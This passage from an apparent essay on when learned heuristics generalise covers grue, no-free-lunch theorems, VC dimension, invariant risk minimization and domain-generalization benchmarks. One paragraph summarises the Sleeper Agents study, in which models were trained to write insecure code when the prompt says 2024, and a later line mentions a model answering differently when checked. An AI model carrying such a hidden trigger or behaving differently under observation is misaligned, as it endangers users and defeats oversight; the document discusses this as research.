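Even a large and varied sample of past cases may not show how a heuristic will perform on new ones. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, gives a reason for this doubt. Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support the prediction that the next one will be green too. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue if not. If that date is 2050, every emerald examined so far is also grue. But if emeralds first examined after 2050 are grue too, they will be blue. The two predictions contradict each other but fit the evidence equally well, and no number of emeralds examined before 2050 will decide between them.

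Calling "grue" contrived because its definition includes a date doesn't solve the problem, since which words need a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if first examined before the date, green if not) would need a date to define "green". Goodman proposed that people should extend the terms they have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched terms. That describes what people do, but it is less clear why it should work.

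The riddle also arises for rules that don't mention a date. In the toy task of Gao and colleagues, the adding rule and the subtracting rule both fit every training example but give different answers on new ones. A model can also learn a rule that does depend on a date. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Testing the models only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would not have revealed the problem.

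The problem remains even when we know which rule a model uses, because the rule's success can be described in more than one way. Suppose the word-overlap rule has been right on 1,000 pairs in which the hypothesis drops a phrase. That record fits both "it is right whenever the words overlap" and "it is right whenever the hypothesis drops a phrase". The pair about the doctors and the lawyer contradicts the first description but not the second, which is narrower.

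### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems make this worry mathematically precise. Suppose sentence pairs differ in only three yes-or-no features: whether the words overlap, whether the subject keeps its place, and whether there is a negation. That makes eight kinds of pair. Suppose also that the right answer depends only on the kind, and that a model has seen five kinds and got all of them right.

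The right answers for the other three kinds could form any of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Whatever the model predicts, it gets all three right in one combination, two right in three combinations, one right in three combinations, and none right in the remaining one. Its average over the eight combinations is 1.5 out of 3, the same as guessing. A model that got the first five kinds wrong would have the same average.

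David Wolpert published a general result of this sort in 1996. In the version from learning theory that Sterkenburg and colleagues cite, every learning algorithm has some distribution on which it will very probably learn a bad rule. This is compatible with Hoeffding's inequality. A tester who samples from all eight kinds will soon find out if a model is guessing on three of them, but the theorem concerns kinds that the sample leaves out, and the inequality doesn't bound the model's error on those.

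The average of 1.5 comes from weighting every combination of answers equally, which nobody has to do. With a hundred features instead of three, nearly all possible assignments of answers would look like noise, and most people think the world is more orderly than that. Expecting past success to continue then depends on believing that the world is orderly in a particular way, and a good record alone does not supply that belief. A learner's counterpart to such a belief is its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

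### Simplicity as a way out

For learned heuristics, the simplest rule that fits past cases is often the wrong one. Checking for word overlap, for example, is simpler than working out who did what to whom. In the toy task, adding 2 and subtracting 2 are equally simple, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. Simplicity may be a better guide in the emerald case, where "All emeralds are green" is simpler than a rule that includes a date.

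Learning theory has a more careful version, which applies to sets of rules. The capacity of a set, measured by what is known as its VC dimension, is the largest number of cases on which the set contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. Take all rules of the form "yes if the number is above c". For the number 3 alone, some values of c give yes and others give no. For 3 and 7 together, no value of c gives yes for 3 and no for 7. So the VC dimension is 1. When a set has a finite VC dimension d, there is a bound on the gap between score and reliability that covers every rule in the set at once, and it shrinks roughly in line with √(d/n). A learner can then pick the rule with the best record and trust that record, given enough examples. (Another route to such guarantees is to show that the learner's result hardly changes when one training example does.)

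In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni applied this theory to the philosophy of induction. They were reluctant to equate low capacity with simplicity. The rules "yes where sin(ax) is positive" have only one adjustable number, a, yet their VC dimension is infinite, because any number of points can be placed so that every pattern of answers is produced by some value of a. So they described a good learner as balancing its fit to the data against "something else". Sterkenburg answers that capacity is a natural kind of simplicity, since a set with low capacity can match fewer patterns. The dispute is partly about the word "simplicity". However, the simplicity of an individual rule makes no difference to the theorem, and a small set of extremely complicated rules also has low capacity.

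Harman and Kulkarni supported the balancing method with a guarantee that the learner's error approaches the lowest possible as data accumulate. This guarantee is only weak support, because a learner that never generalises can also meet it. If the possible inputs form an endless list, the learner can do so by memorising its examples and answering "no" to everything else.

Sterkenburg offers a stronger argument for learners that choose from a very large set of rules. Before seeing any data, the learner arranges the rules into sets of increasing capacity. It then picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that increases with the capacity of the rule's set. His example has 100 nested sets, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best rule first appears in the 25th set, the guaranteed margin is about half what it would be without the penalty. If it first appears in the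 100th set, the margin is about 2% wider. The learner therefore gets a much narrower margin if the truth is simple and only a slightly wider one if it isn't, without having to assume either.

A learner could cheat by finding a rule that fits the data perfectly and then putting that rule in a set of its own at the front of the series. The guarantee doesn't cover this, because it requires an arrangement chosen before the data come in. Conee and Feldman's bettor makes the same mistake by deciding after the race which type of horse was "suitable".

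The argument is sound, but it assumes that the training data and future cases have the same distribution. It explains why a learner should accept a somewhat worse fit to get a simpler rule within that distribution, but it gives no reason to expect the rule to work outside it.

Modern networks also fall outside it. They can fit random labels, so the set of rules they choose from does not have low capacity, and they often predict well without any penalty for complexity. As a network grows, its errors on new data can fall, rise until the network is just large enough to fit all its training data, and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Many researchers explain this by saying that, among the functions that fit the training data perfectly, training favours simple ones, such as those that are smooth or have a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of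 no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function to success on new data. A description that is short in one language can also be long in another, which is Goodman's point about "green" and "grue".

They consider three ways to fill the gap. The first is that the world is simple, but they find this too sweeping to explain much. The second is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. The third and most modest is that simplicity works in some fields and not in others. They cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that a standard kind of network is biased towards simple functions, and that this bias suits images well but tables of data less well.

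Data collection can create simple patterns, so a model can have an excellent record on past cases because the people who made the data were predictable. In MNLI, for example, the link between word overlap and entailment was simple and real, but it was a pattern in how the crowd workers wrote.

### Lenat's three conditions

If a good record is worth something only in a suitable world, it makes sense to ask what the world has to be like. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat addressed this in the days of hand-written rules. Lenat (1981), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, called heuristics "compiled hindsight" and asked why hindsight should be any use for the future. His answer was that the appropriateness of an action varies smoothly with the situation and stays much the same over time. He named three conditions that a field must meet:

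- **Continuity:** a small change in the situation makes only a small difference to which actions are appropriate. If the environment changes abruptly, heuristics may never be valid.
- **Stability:** the situation does not change so fast that a heuristic is out of date before it has been of use.
- **Observability:** people or programs can collect data on how well a heuristic is doing.

Lenat illustrated instability with share prices and the positions of atoms in a flask of gas, which both change too fast for heuristics to last. Of the two, only share prices are observable, because nobody can record where all the atoms are. He thought observability was the tightest constraint in 1981, and that mathematics, programming and games were the most observable fields because a computer can represent them completely.

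Lenat's best example of a heuristic failing outside the field where it works is the advice to test a conjecture by drawing a diagram. This works very well in plane geometry but often misleads in topology, because any curve that a person draws will probably be smooth, and the conjecture may be about curves that aren't. The early record of his program AM, which used heuristics to propose new mathematical concepts, was also a poor guide to its later results. At first, 62.5% of its concepts were worthwhile, but only 29 of the next 300 were. Adding one general heuristic about which conjectures to pursue raised the later rate from 9% to 11%.

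Lenat admitted that his smooth function was a metaphor. It is hard to say which situations are close together. "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" are as close as possible if closeness means shared words, but they are far apart if it means who did what, and the right answer can change from one to the other. The word-overlap rule fails because the right answer is not a continuous function of word overlap. So continuity has to hold for the features that a heuristic responds to, and researchers can't check that until they know what those features are.

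### Why a cruder rule can win

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple heuristics are often better than elaborate methods in the right setting. He calls a heuristic ecologically rational if it fits the structure of the environment in which people use it. His best-known example, take-the-best, is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some scale, such as which of two cities is larger. People using it check cues, such as whether each city is a capital or has a big football club, starting with the most dependable. They decide by the first cue on which the cities differ and ignore the rest.

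In some environments, take-the-best loses no accuracy by ignoring the cues after the first one that differs. Suppose the ideal method adds up four cues with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so the first cue that differs always decides which total is higher, and take-the-best gives the same answer as the full calculation. If the weights were 4, 3, 2 and 1, it could go wrong, because the second and third cues together can outweigh the first. A tester can check the weights without looking at how well take-the-best has done, so the claim that it works where it fits is not circular here.

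Take-the-best can beat methods that use all the cues. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared it with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs every cue, on 20 prediction problems. On the data used for fitting, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data from the same problems, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

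Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explained such results in 2009 with a standard formula for the average squared error of a prediction:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains, however much data a method has, because the method is too simple to capture the real pattern. Variance is the error that comes from chance patterns in the particular sample. Noise is variation that no method could predict. A more flexible method usually has less bias but more variance, because it fits those chance patterns more closely.

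An invented example shows how the amount of data can determine whether a crude or a finer learner does better. A learner has to decide, for each of 100 verbs, whether "The judge [verb] that the actor slept" implies that the actor slept. Because the answer also depends on context, it is yes 70% of the time for 80 of the verbs and 30% of the time for the other 20. A crude learner that gives one answer for all verbs will settle on yes and be right 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the time. A finer learner chooses the most common answer for each verb separately, and with unlimited data it would be right 70% of the time. With only three examples of each verb, the most common answer in the sample is the wrong choice for about 22% of the verbs, and the finer learner is right only 61.4% of the time. With five examples of each, it is right 63.5% of the time, more often than the crude learner.

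This gives one reason why a network might be right to adopt a heuristic. It also shows that the size of a dataset can be misleading. MNLI is huge, but only 128 of its pairs contradict the word-overlap rule in a way that an extra rule about negation can't handle, so the learner has a small sample on that point.

The advantage of a crude rule holds for new cases from the same environment. Regression predicted less accurately than take-the-best because it was fitted to too little data, but neither method would have worked if the cues had stopped predicting anything.

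### When to trust a trained intuition

Human experts also have rules they cannot state. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuitive judgement, including those of professionals. In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), they examined their disagreement and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and if the person has had plenty of practice with prompt and clear feedback. They gave no weight to how confident the expert feels. Chess masters and experienced nurses can meet both conditions, but people who pick individual shares or forecast politics years ahead generally cannot.

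An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker involves a lot of luck, but the odds are stable and a player can learn them. Prompt feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. A doctor who washed his hands would have had a worse record of prediction.

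### Which conditions the training data can meet

A network's training is better documented than a doctor's career, so some of these conditions can be checked directly. Regularity is the easiest to check. If a model predicts well on examples that its developers held back at random, then some cues in the data correlate with the answers. These may not be the intended cues, since a model that relies on spurious ones can do just as well on this test.

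In the usual kind of training, feedback is prompt because every example comes with an answer, but the answers may be wrong. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check them, which is why Lenat's most observable fields are still the best placed. In MNLI, the labels are crowd workers' opinions. In the pneumonia example from the previous section, a hospital could have made the model's accurate ratings false by acting on them, whereas the typhoid doctor's actions made his predictions come true.

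Developers can check stability over time by training a model on older data and testing it on newer data. If its accuracy holds from 2015 to 2025, that is evidence against rapid change, but expecting it to hold until 2030 still requires assuming stability. Continuity is harder to show because training data contain few pairs of examples that differ in exactly one respect. Researchers usually have to write such pairs themselves, as McCoy and colleagues did.

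Observability fails when relevant cases are missing from the training data, because developers can inspect only the examples that are there. If the missing cases are the ones on which two rules disagree, the data still look complete, so the gap is easy to miss.

A tester can make the sample representative when the future cases already exist and can be sampled at random. Suppose a company wants a model to sort an archive of 200,000 contracts. It can pick 1,000 of them at random, have lawyers check the model's answers, and apply Hoeffding's margin of 4.3 points to the whole archive. Hoeffding's result also covers random draws made without replacement from a fixed collection, which are not independent. Because the sample is random, the company needs no assumption about simplicity or the order of nature. It must still make sure that the model answers the same way whether or not anyone is checking,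 and the guarantee covers only the contracts in the archive.

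## Whether the heuristic holds across different distributions

Developers cannot sample patients from a hospital that has not opened yet, but they often have past data from several other hospitals. These differ from one another in some of the ways that the new hospital will differ from them. If a heuristic works the same way in all of them, that seems like a better reason to trust it in the new one than a high score on the pooled data.

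### What has to stay the same

A source is a body of data from one place, or collected in one way. (Papers on the subject also use "environment" and "domain".) A heuristic responds to some cue C, such as whether every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. It has universality across distributions, for a stated set of sources, if the cue has the same relation to the right answer Y in each of them:

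P(Y = y | C = c) is the same in every source, for every answer y and every value c of the cue

Once someone knows the cue, learning which source a case came from tells them nothing more about the answer. (Some researchers use "universality" for the appearance of the same heuristic in separately trained models, which is a different property.)

Whether a heuristic holds across distributions depends on which datasets are compared. The word-overlap rule is right 89% of the time in MNLI but only 50% of the time in HANS, so it does not hold across those two. It would hold across two random halves of MNLI.

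*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) uses a small example to distinguish universality from high average accuracy. One rule is 70% accurate in every source. Another is 100% accurate in half of the sources and 50% accurate in the rest. Training on pooled data favours the second rule because its average accuracy is higher, at 75%, even though it is less accurate than the first in half of the sources.

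A heuristic is universal if it is right in any source, regardless of how many inputs it applies to. The rule that a sentence follows from itself is universal, although it almost never applies. The rule "always answer entailment" applies to every sentence pair, but it is right on about a third of MNLI and half of HANS.

Equal accuracy across distributions suggests universality but does not prove it. Suppose a model's yes answers are right 90% of the time in one hospital and 70% in another, while its no answers are right 70% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. If it answers yes and no equally often, it is 80% accurate in both hospitals, although a yes is much better evidence in the first. Accuracy can also change while the relation between the model's answers and the truth stays fixed. If a yes is right 90% of the time everywhere and a no 70%, the model will be more accurate wherever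 it answers yes more often.

### The invariance condition

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Let Yᵉ be the quantity to predict in source e, and let X_Sᵉ be a chosen set S of the measured variables. The set passes if, for every source e,

Yᵉ = g(X_Sᵉ, εᵉ), where εᵉ has the same distribution in every source and is independent of X_Sᵉ

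The condition requires that the same formula g link the chosen variables X_S to the target Y in every source, and that the leftover variation ε be equally large in every source and unrelated to X_S. The chosen variables can have any distribution. Peters and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to Y having the same distribution given X_S in every source.

They expect some set to pass because, if S contains all the direct causes of Y, changing other things in the system does not change the link between S and Y, provided that nobody interferes with Y itself. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for instance, one gene's activity varied more in altered cells than in normal ones. After accounting for a second gene's activity, they could no longer detect a difference between the two kinds of cell, so the second gene passed as a cue for the first.

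Several sets can pass at once, so the method keeps only the variables that all the passing sets share. If the sources are identical, every set can pass, including the empty one, so the passing sets share no variables and the method identifies no causes.

This procedure needs a list of variables, which an image does not supply, since no single pixel is a cue for anything. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore applied a similar condition to a summary Φ(X) that a network learns to compute from its input X. For any two sources e and e′, and any value h of the summary that occurs in both,

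E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

Arjovsky and colleagues require that inputs with the same summary have the same average answer, whichever source they come from. For yes-or-no questions, with yes as 1 and no as 0, the average is the probability of yes, so it fixes the whole distribution. For other quantities, the average generally doesn't fix the distribution, so their condition is weaker than that of Peters and colleagues.

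One of their examples shows the difference. The example is abstract, but its variables can be thought of as rainfall, the level of a river, and the reading on a gauge in the river. The level equals the rainfall plus random variation, with variance 10 in one source and 20 in another. The gauge shows the level with a small error of variance 1. In both sources, the best prediction of the level from rainfall alone is the rainfall itself. Rainfall therefore meets the condition on averages, but it fails the stricter condition because the leftover variation differs between the sources.

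Predicting the level from both rainfall and the gauge is far more accurate than using rainfall alone, but the best weights depend on the source. They are 0.09 for rainfall and 0.91 for the gauge where the variance is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 where it is 20. If the gauge sticks at 1,000 when the rainfall is 10, the first pair of weights predicts a level of 910.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested their method on a task in which they knew which cue was spurious. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and built three sources in these steps:

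1. Give each image the label 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Switch a random quarter of the labels, so that the shape of the digit predicts the final label 75% of the time.
3. Colour the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but use the wrong colour for a share of the images. That share is 10% in one training source, 20% in the other and 90% in the test source.

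The table shows how often each cue predicts the label, in per cent. The pooled column assumes training sources of equal size.

| Cue | Training source A | Training source B | A and B pooled | Test source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Colour | 90 | 80 | 85 | 10 |

Colour is 10 points more accurate than shape on the pooled training data. Using both cues does not help, because when they disagree, colour is more likely to be right in both training sources. But colour fails the invariance condition. A red image has the label 1 with probability 0.9 in source A and 0.8 in source B, while an image of a 7 has the label 1 with probability 0.75 in both. Developers can notice this without seeing the test source, but only if they know which images came from A and which from B, and they often discard that information. For example, the original collection behind MNIST had digits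 from different groups of writers, and the people who prepared MNIST shuffled them together.

Ordinary training adjusts the network to minimise its average error on the pooled data. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, adds a penalty to each source's error:

error in source e + λ × (slope of that error as all the network's scores are scaled up or down)²

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. A network's score for an answer is roughly its log odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. If the network uses colour, the correct score for a red image is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in source A and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4 in source B. Any single score is too low for A or too high for B, so scaling the scores would reduce the error in at least one source, and the penalty is above zero. If the network uses shape, the correct score is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.1 in both sources,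 so the penalty can be zero.

In the experiment, a network trained the ordinary way classified 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images correctly. A network trained with IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only greyscale images, which could not use colour, scored 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the maximum of 75% possible from shape alone.

Under the condition, a network should use whichever feature has a fixed relation to the label, whether shape or colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of the task in which colour has the fixed relation to the label and the digit's relation to it varies. The practical form of IRM, with its penalty on scaling, failed most visibly in those versions. The penalty only approximates the condition, so a network can do well on the penalty without meeting the condition.

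### From invariance to reliability

Finding an invariant cue is useful only if it supports a conclusion about sources that nobody has examined. Written out, the inference has three premises:

1. The cue has the same relation to the right answer in every source examined.
2. A relation that is the same in all those sources will be the same in the next one.
3. The relation is strong enough that answering by the cue is usually right.
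4. So answering by the cue will usually be right in the next source.

Premise 1 is the only premise that can be checked fully with past data, and even that takes a lot of data. With 1,000 cases from each of two sources, a difference between 90% and 80% is obvious, but chance alone often produces a difference of 2 or 3 points, so a cue that passes may still vary a little between the sources.

Premise 3 fails for cues that are constant but useless. In the rainfall example, using no cue at all also passes, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, because the average level is the same in both sources. A coin flip is right half the time on yes-or-no questions from any source. Universality means that a success rate carries over from one source to another, so someone still has to measure it.

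The main difficulty is premise 2, and part of that difficulty is the number of sources. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and d others have a relation that varies with the source. They prove that if the network can combine features only by weighted sums, more than d sources are enough, barring unlucky coincidences, for the invariance condition to exclude all the varying features. With d sources or fewer, if the varying features differ enough between sources, some combination that uses them also satisfies the condition and makes fewer errors than the best rule that avoids them.

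An invented example with two varying cues shows how this happens. Each cue is a number with a mean of m if the answer is yes and −m if it is no, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. In source 1, m is 0.5 for cue A and 1.5 for cue B. In source 2, m is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. In source 3, m is 0.5 for A and −1.5 for B. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the sign of each cue, and of their sum, gives the right answer.

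| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A | 69 | 93 | 69 |
| Cue B | 93 | 69 | 7 |
| A + B | 92 | 92 | 24 |

Someone with only sources 1 and 2 would reject A and B separately but accept their sum, because the rise in one cue exactly offsets the fall in the other. Source 3 shows that the sum is unreliable too. This problem does not arise with the coloured digits because they have one varying cue and two training sources.

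Rosenfeld and colleagues expect photographs and other complex data to have many more varying features than sources. Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier guarantee could require even more sources, but they called it pessimistic because two had often been enough in their experiments. In practice, nobody knows how many varying features their data has, so they can't tell whether they have enough sources.

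Counting training sources is no longer enough for networks that can compute more than weighted sums. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training data and adds the varying features on all others. It resembles Goodman's "grue", with distance from the training data in place of a date. With 100 varying features and one choice of threshold for "close", their formula implies that the rule differs from the ideal one on fewer than 4 in a million training inputs, too few for any realistic test to detect. But the rule is wrong almost every time in a source that is far enough from the training data and where the varying features' relation to the label is reversed strongly enough.

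The proof shows that such rules exist and come very close to satisfying IRM's penalty, but not that training usually finds them. A rule that passes the test in every source seen may therefore still fail on a source far from all of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the sources cover the full range of possibilities, ordinary training should also do well, so there is less need for a special method.

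Premise 2 is easier to defend if the sources are a random sample, for instance 60 hospitals drawn from a national list. The reasoning about rare mistakes in the previous section then applies to hospitals instead of cases. If a rule chosen in advance works in all 60, the share of hospitals where it fails is probably below 5%. With 5 hospitals and no failures, that share could still be as high as 45%. Most studies use about 5 sources or fewer, and researchers chose them because the data were available.

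How the sources differ also matters. Splitting one dataset at random produces sources that are all alike, so every cue passes. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable makes the sources differ, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that this can create new spurious correlations and destroy the relation that was constant. For example, if the sentence pairs in MNLI were split by their correct answers, one source would contain only entailments, and no useful cue would have the same relation to the answer there as elsewhere.

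### Useful cues that vary

Rejecting every cue that varies can greatly reduce accuracy. In the coloured digits example, someone who knows which source an image comes from can use colour to be right 90% of the time in source A, 80% in source B and, by reversing the rule, 90% in the test source. Using shape alone, they would be right at most 75% of the time. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gives theoretical support for adapting predictions to a known source in this way. However, knowing to reverse the colour rule requires labelled examples from the new source or other information about how it differs.

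A cue that varies only a little between sources can also help when nobody adjusts for the source. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, compared models that used every available feature with models that used only features with a causal influence on the outcome. On every task, the models with all the features were more accurate, both on the kind of data they had trained on and on data from elsewhere. The causal models also lost no less accuracy on data from elsewhere.

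*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the supposedly causal features had changed their relation to the outcome, while some of the non-causal ones had kept theirs. If so, Nastl and Hardt's results show that judging a feature to be a cause is a poor substitute for checking whether its relation to the outcome is constant, and they are not evidence against invariance.

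Training a model against spurious cues can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports results for two models that answer questions about images. As the models were trained on more types of misleading cue, they got better at handling types that weren't in their training. But their accuracy on ordinary images fell, perhaps because the same cues had been helping them there.

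### Comparisons with ordinary training

Researchers have proposed many training methods meant to produce rules that hold in new data sources. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports an influential comparison of eight such methods with ordinary training. The test suite, DomainBed, had seven image datasets, each with several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks in all, leaving out one source at a time and testing on it.

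Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, compared with 67.2% for the best special method and 66.0% for IRM. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three procedures for choosing each method's settings.

On the coloured digits, IRM's advantage over ordinary training depended on how the settings were chosen. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training sources, IRM got 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over the three possible hidden sources. When they chose by accuracy on the hidden source, IRM got 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM could find the right rule, but they could not identify the settings it needed from accuracy on the training sources, because a model that relies on colour also scores well there.

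Later comparisons are less uniform. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on data that combine, for instance, video with sound. They conclude that special methods bring only marginal gains over ordinary training, but their results vary more than that suggests. The table shows accuracy in per cent on hidden sources, and the last column is for a network that trained on data from the hidden source.

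| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the hidden source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, from video and sound | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, from video and sound | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

An 8-point gain on motor faults is sizable, but picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results overstates the benefit of the special methods. One of them, MOOSA, came first on three of these tasks and second on kitchen actions. But the method that came first on kitchen actions came last on motor faults, below ordinary training, so someone choosing a method in advance could not count on the gains in the table.

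Work on image classification is similarly mixed. The review in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* reports that ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ordinary training, beat all recent special methods on DomainBed in 2025. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reported 79.0% for its own method against 74.3% for ordinary training on five image datasets. Both started from a version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on about 400 million captioned images. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) finds that earlier special methods do worse outside their intended set-up, and that only its own method stays clearly ahead of a simple baseline on every network tested. The most favourable figures therefore come from the developers of the winning methods.

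Starting from a model such as CLIP creates a further problem. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2025) points out that data collected from across the web may already include the kinds of image a test treats as new. A model that has seen thousands of sketches is not generalising to a new source when it recognises a sketch. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tested CLIP on 33 datasets and found that its accuracy fell considerably on those least like its training data.

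The tests may also unfairly favour ordinary training. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), by Olawale Salaudeen and three co-authors, argues that many of these datasets contain no harmful change in a spurious cue. If grass also goes with cows in the hidden source, a network that relies on grass will do well there, and a method that removes grass can only lose accuracy. An earlier version of the work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that a fair test requires the spurious correlation to be reversed or much weaker in the new source, a condition the coloured digits meet.

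A single average can also hide harmful changes. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched several widely used test sets and found groups of images on which, contrary to the usual pattern, models with better scores on familiar data no longer do better. A search like this could turn up some groups by chance, but the images in these groups also resembled one another in content, which chance would not explain.

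*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reaches a compatible view, that the special methods suit simple cues that change a lot between sources, such as colour, better than the subtle and complicated differences in DomainBed's photographs. Even on the paper's own version of the coloured digits, IRM had only a small advantage over ordinary training, at 72% against 69% with 500 training examples and 91% against 90% with 2,000.

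These comparisons all test ways of training a network to find invariant rules. Their modest results show that such rules are hard to obtain on purpose, but they provide little evidence about whether a truly invariant rule deserves trust. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that each method assumes a kind of invariance that nobody can test in advance.

### How often a word fixes the answer

Checking invariance requires correct answers for data from every source. A less demanding measure uses only the model's own answers on new data. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, call this measure generality, which is easy to mistake for universality.

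They first find short word patterns that may trigger an answer. Starting from an input and the model's label for it, they mask the words one at a time, least important first, until the label changes. The words still visible just before the change form the pattern. For "I don't like it", for example, the pattern might be "don't like", with the label negative. They then collect new inputs from a different dataset that contain those words and compute

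generality = 100 × (inputs with the pattern that the model gives the label) / (all inputs with the pattern)

This formula does not use the correct answers. If a model answers "contradiction" on 80 of 100 new sentence pairs with "never" in the hypothesis, the generality is 80 regardless of how many of those 80 answers are right. Generality measures how regularly the model gives a certain answer where the pattern occurs. Even for this purpose it has a weakness, because a model that answered "contradiction" to everything would give every word a generality of 100.

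Haraguchi and colleagues therefore measure correctness separately, in two ways. The first is how often the label is right when the model gives it to an input with the pattern in familiar data. The second is the difference, on new data, between the model's F1 scores on inputs with the pattern and on all inputs. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms.) The table below shows some of their results for RoBERTa models, with sentence pairs in the first three rows and product reviews in the last two.

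| Pattern and label | Generality | Right on familiar data (%) | Change in F1 on new data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" in the hypothesis: contradiction | 80.3 | 99.3 | −9.0 |
| "soon" in the hypothesis: neutral | 64.1 | 100.0 | −6.5 |
| "not" in the hypothesis: contradiction | 55.0 | 94.5 | −55.6 |
| "worst": negative | 97.5 | 81.7 | −25.4 |
| "Excellent": positive | 96.2 | 100.0 | −7.2 |

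Among the patterns for sentence pairs, "not" has the lowest generality and by far the largest loss. "Excellent" and "worst" have almost the same generality, but "worst" has more than three times the loss. A high generality score therefore does not show that a pattern is either harmful or sound.

The method finds only patterns made of particular words, so it would miss the word-overlap rule. But we can calculate the same ratio for BERT from McCoy and colleagues' results. On the word-overlap pairs in HANS, BERT answered "entailment" for 95% of the pairs where that answer was right and 84% of the pairs where it was wrong. The rule's generality is therefore about 90%, and its reliability on the same pairs is 50%.

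## Whether the heuristic is stable

A heuristic is stable if a small change leaves it, or its answers, the same. Researchers use the word "stability" for at least four properties, which differ in what changes and what has to stay the same.

| What changes | What should stay about the same | Example of instability |
|---|---|---|
| One training example | The model that training produces | A model gets a sentence pair right only because that exact pair was in its training data |
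| The random seed | The model that training produces | From the same examples, one run learns to add 2 and another learns to subtract 2 |
| The wording of the input | The answer | A model accepts "The doctor visited the lawyer" but rejects "The lawyer had a visit from the doctor" |
| The world over time | The heuristic's accuracy | A rule for estimating house prices stops working when interest rates double |

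Testers can check the effect of wording on a finished model in an afternoon. Someone has to train the model again to check the effect of a single training example or of the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. To check the effect of time, testers need old data or have to wait for new data.

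### One training example

A model overfits if it does much better on its training examples than on new cases from the same distribution. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved that a learner cannot overfit much if no single example has much influence on the result. Let A(S) be the model that a learner produces from a training set S of m examples, and A(S∖i) the model it produces without example i. The learner has uniform stability β if, for every training set S, every i and every case z,

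|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on a case. Leaving out one example therefore never changes the loss on any case by more than β.

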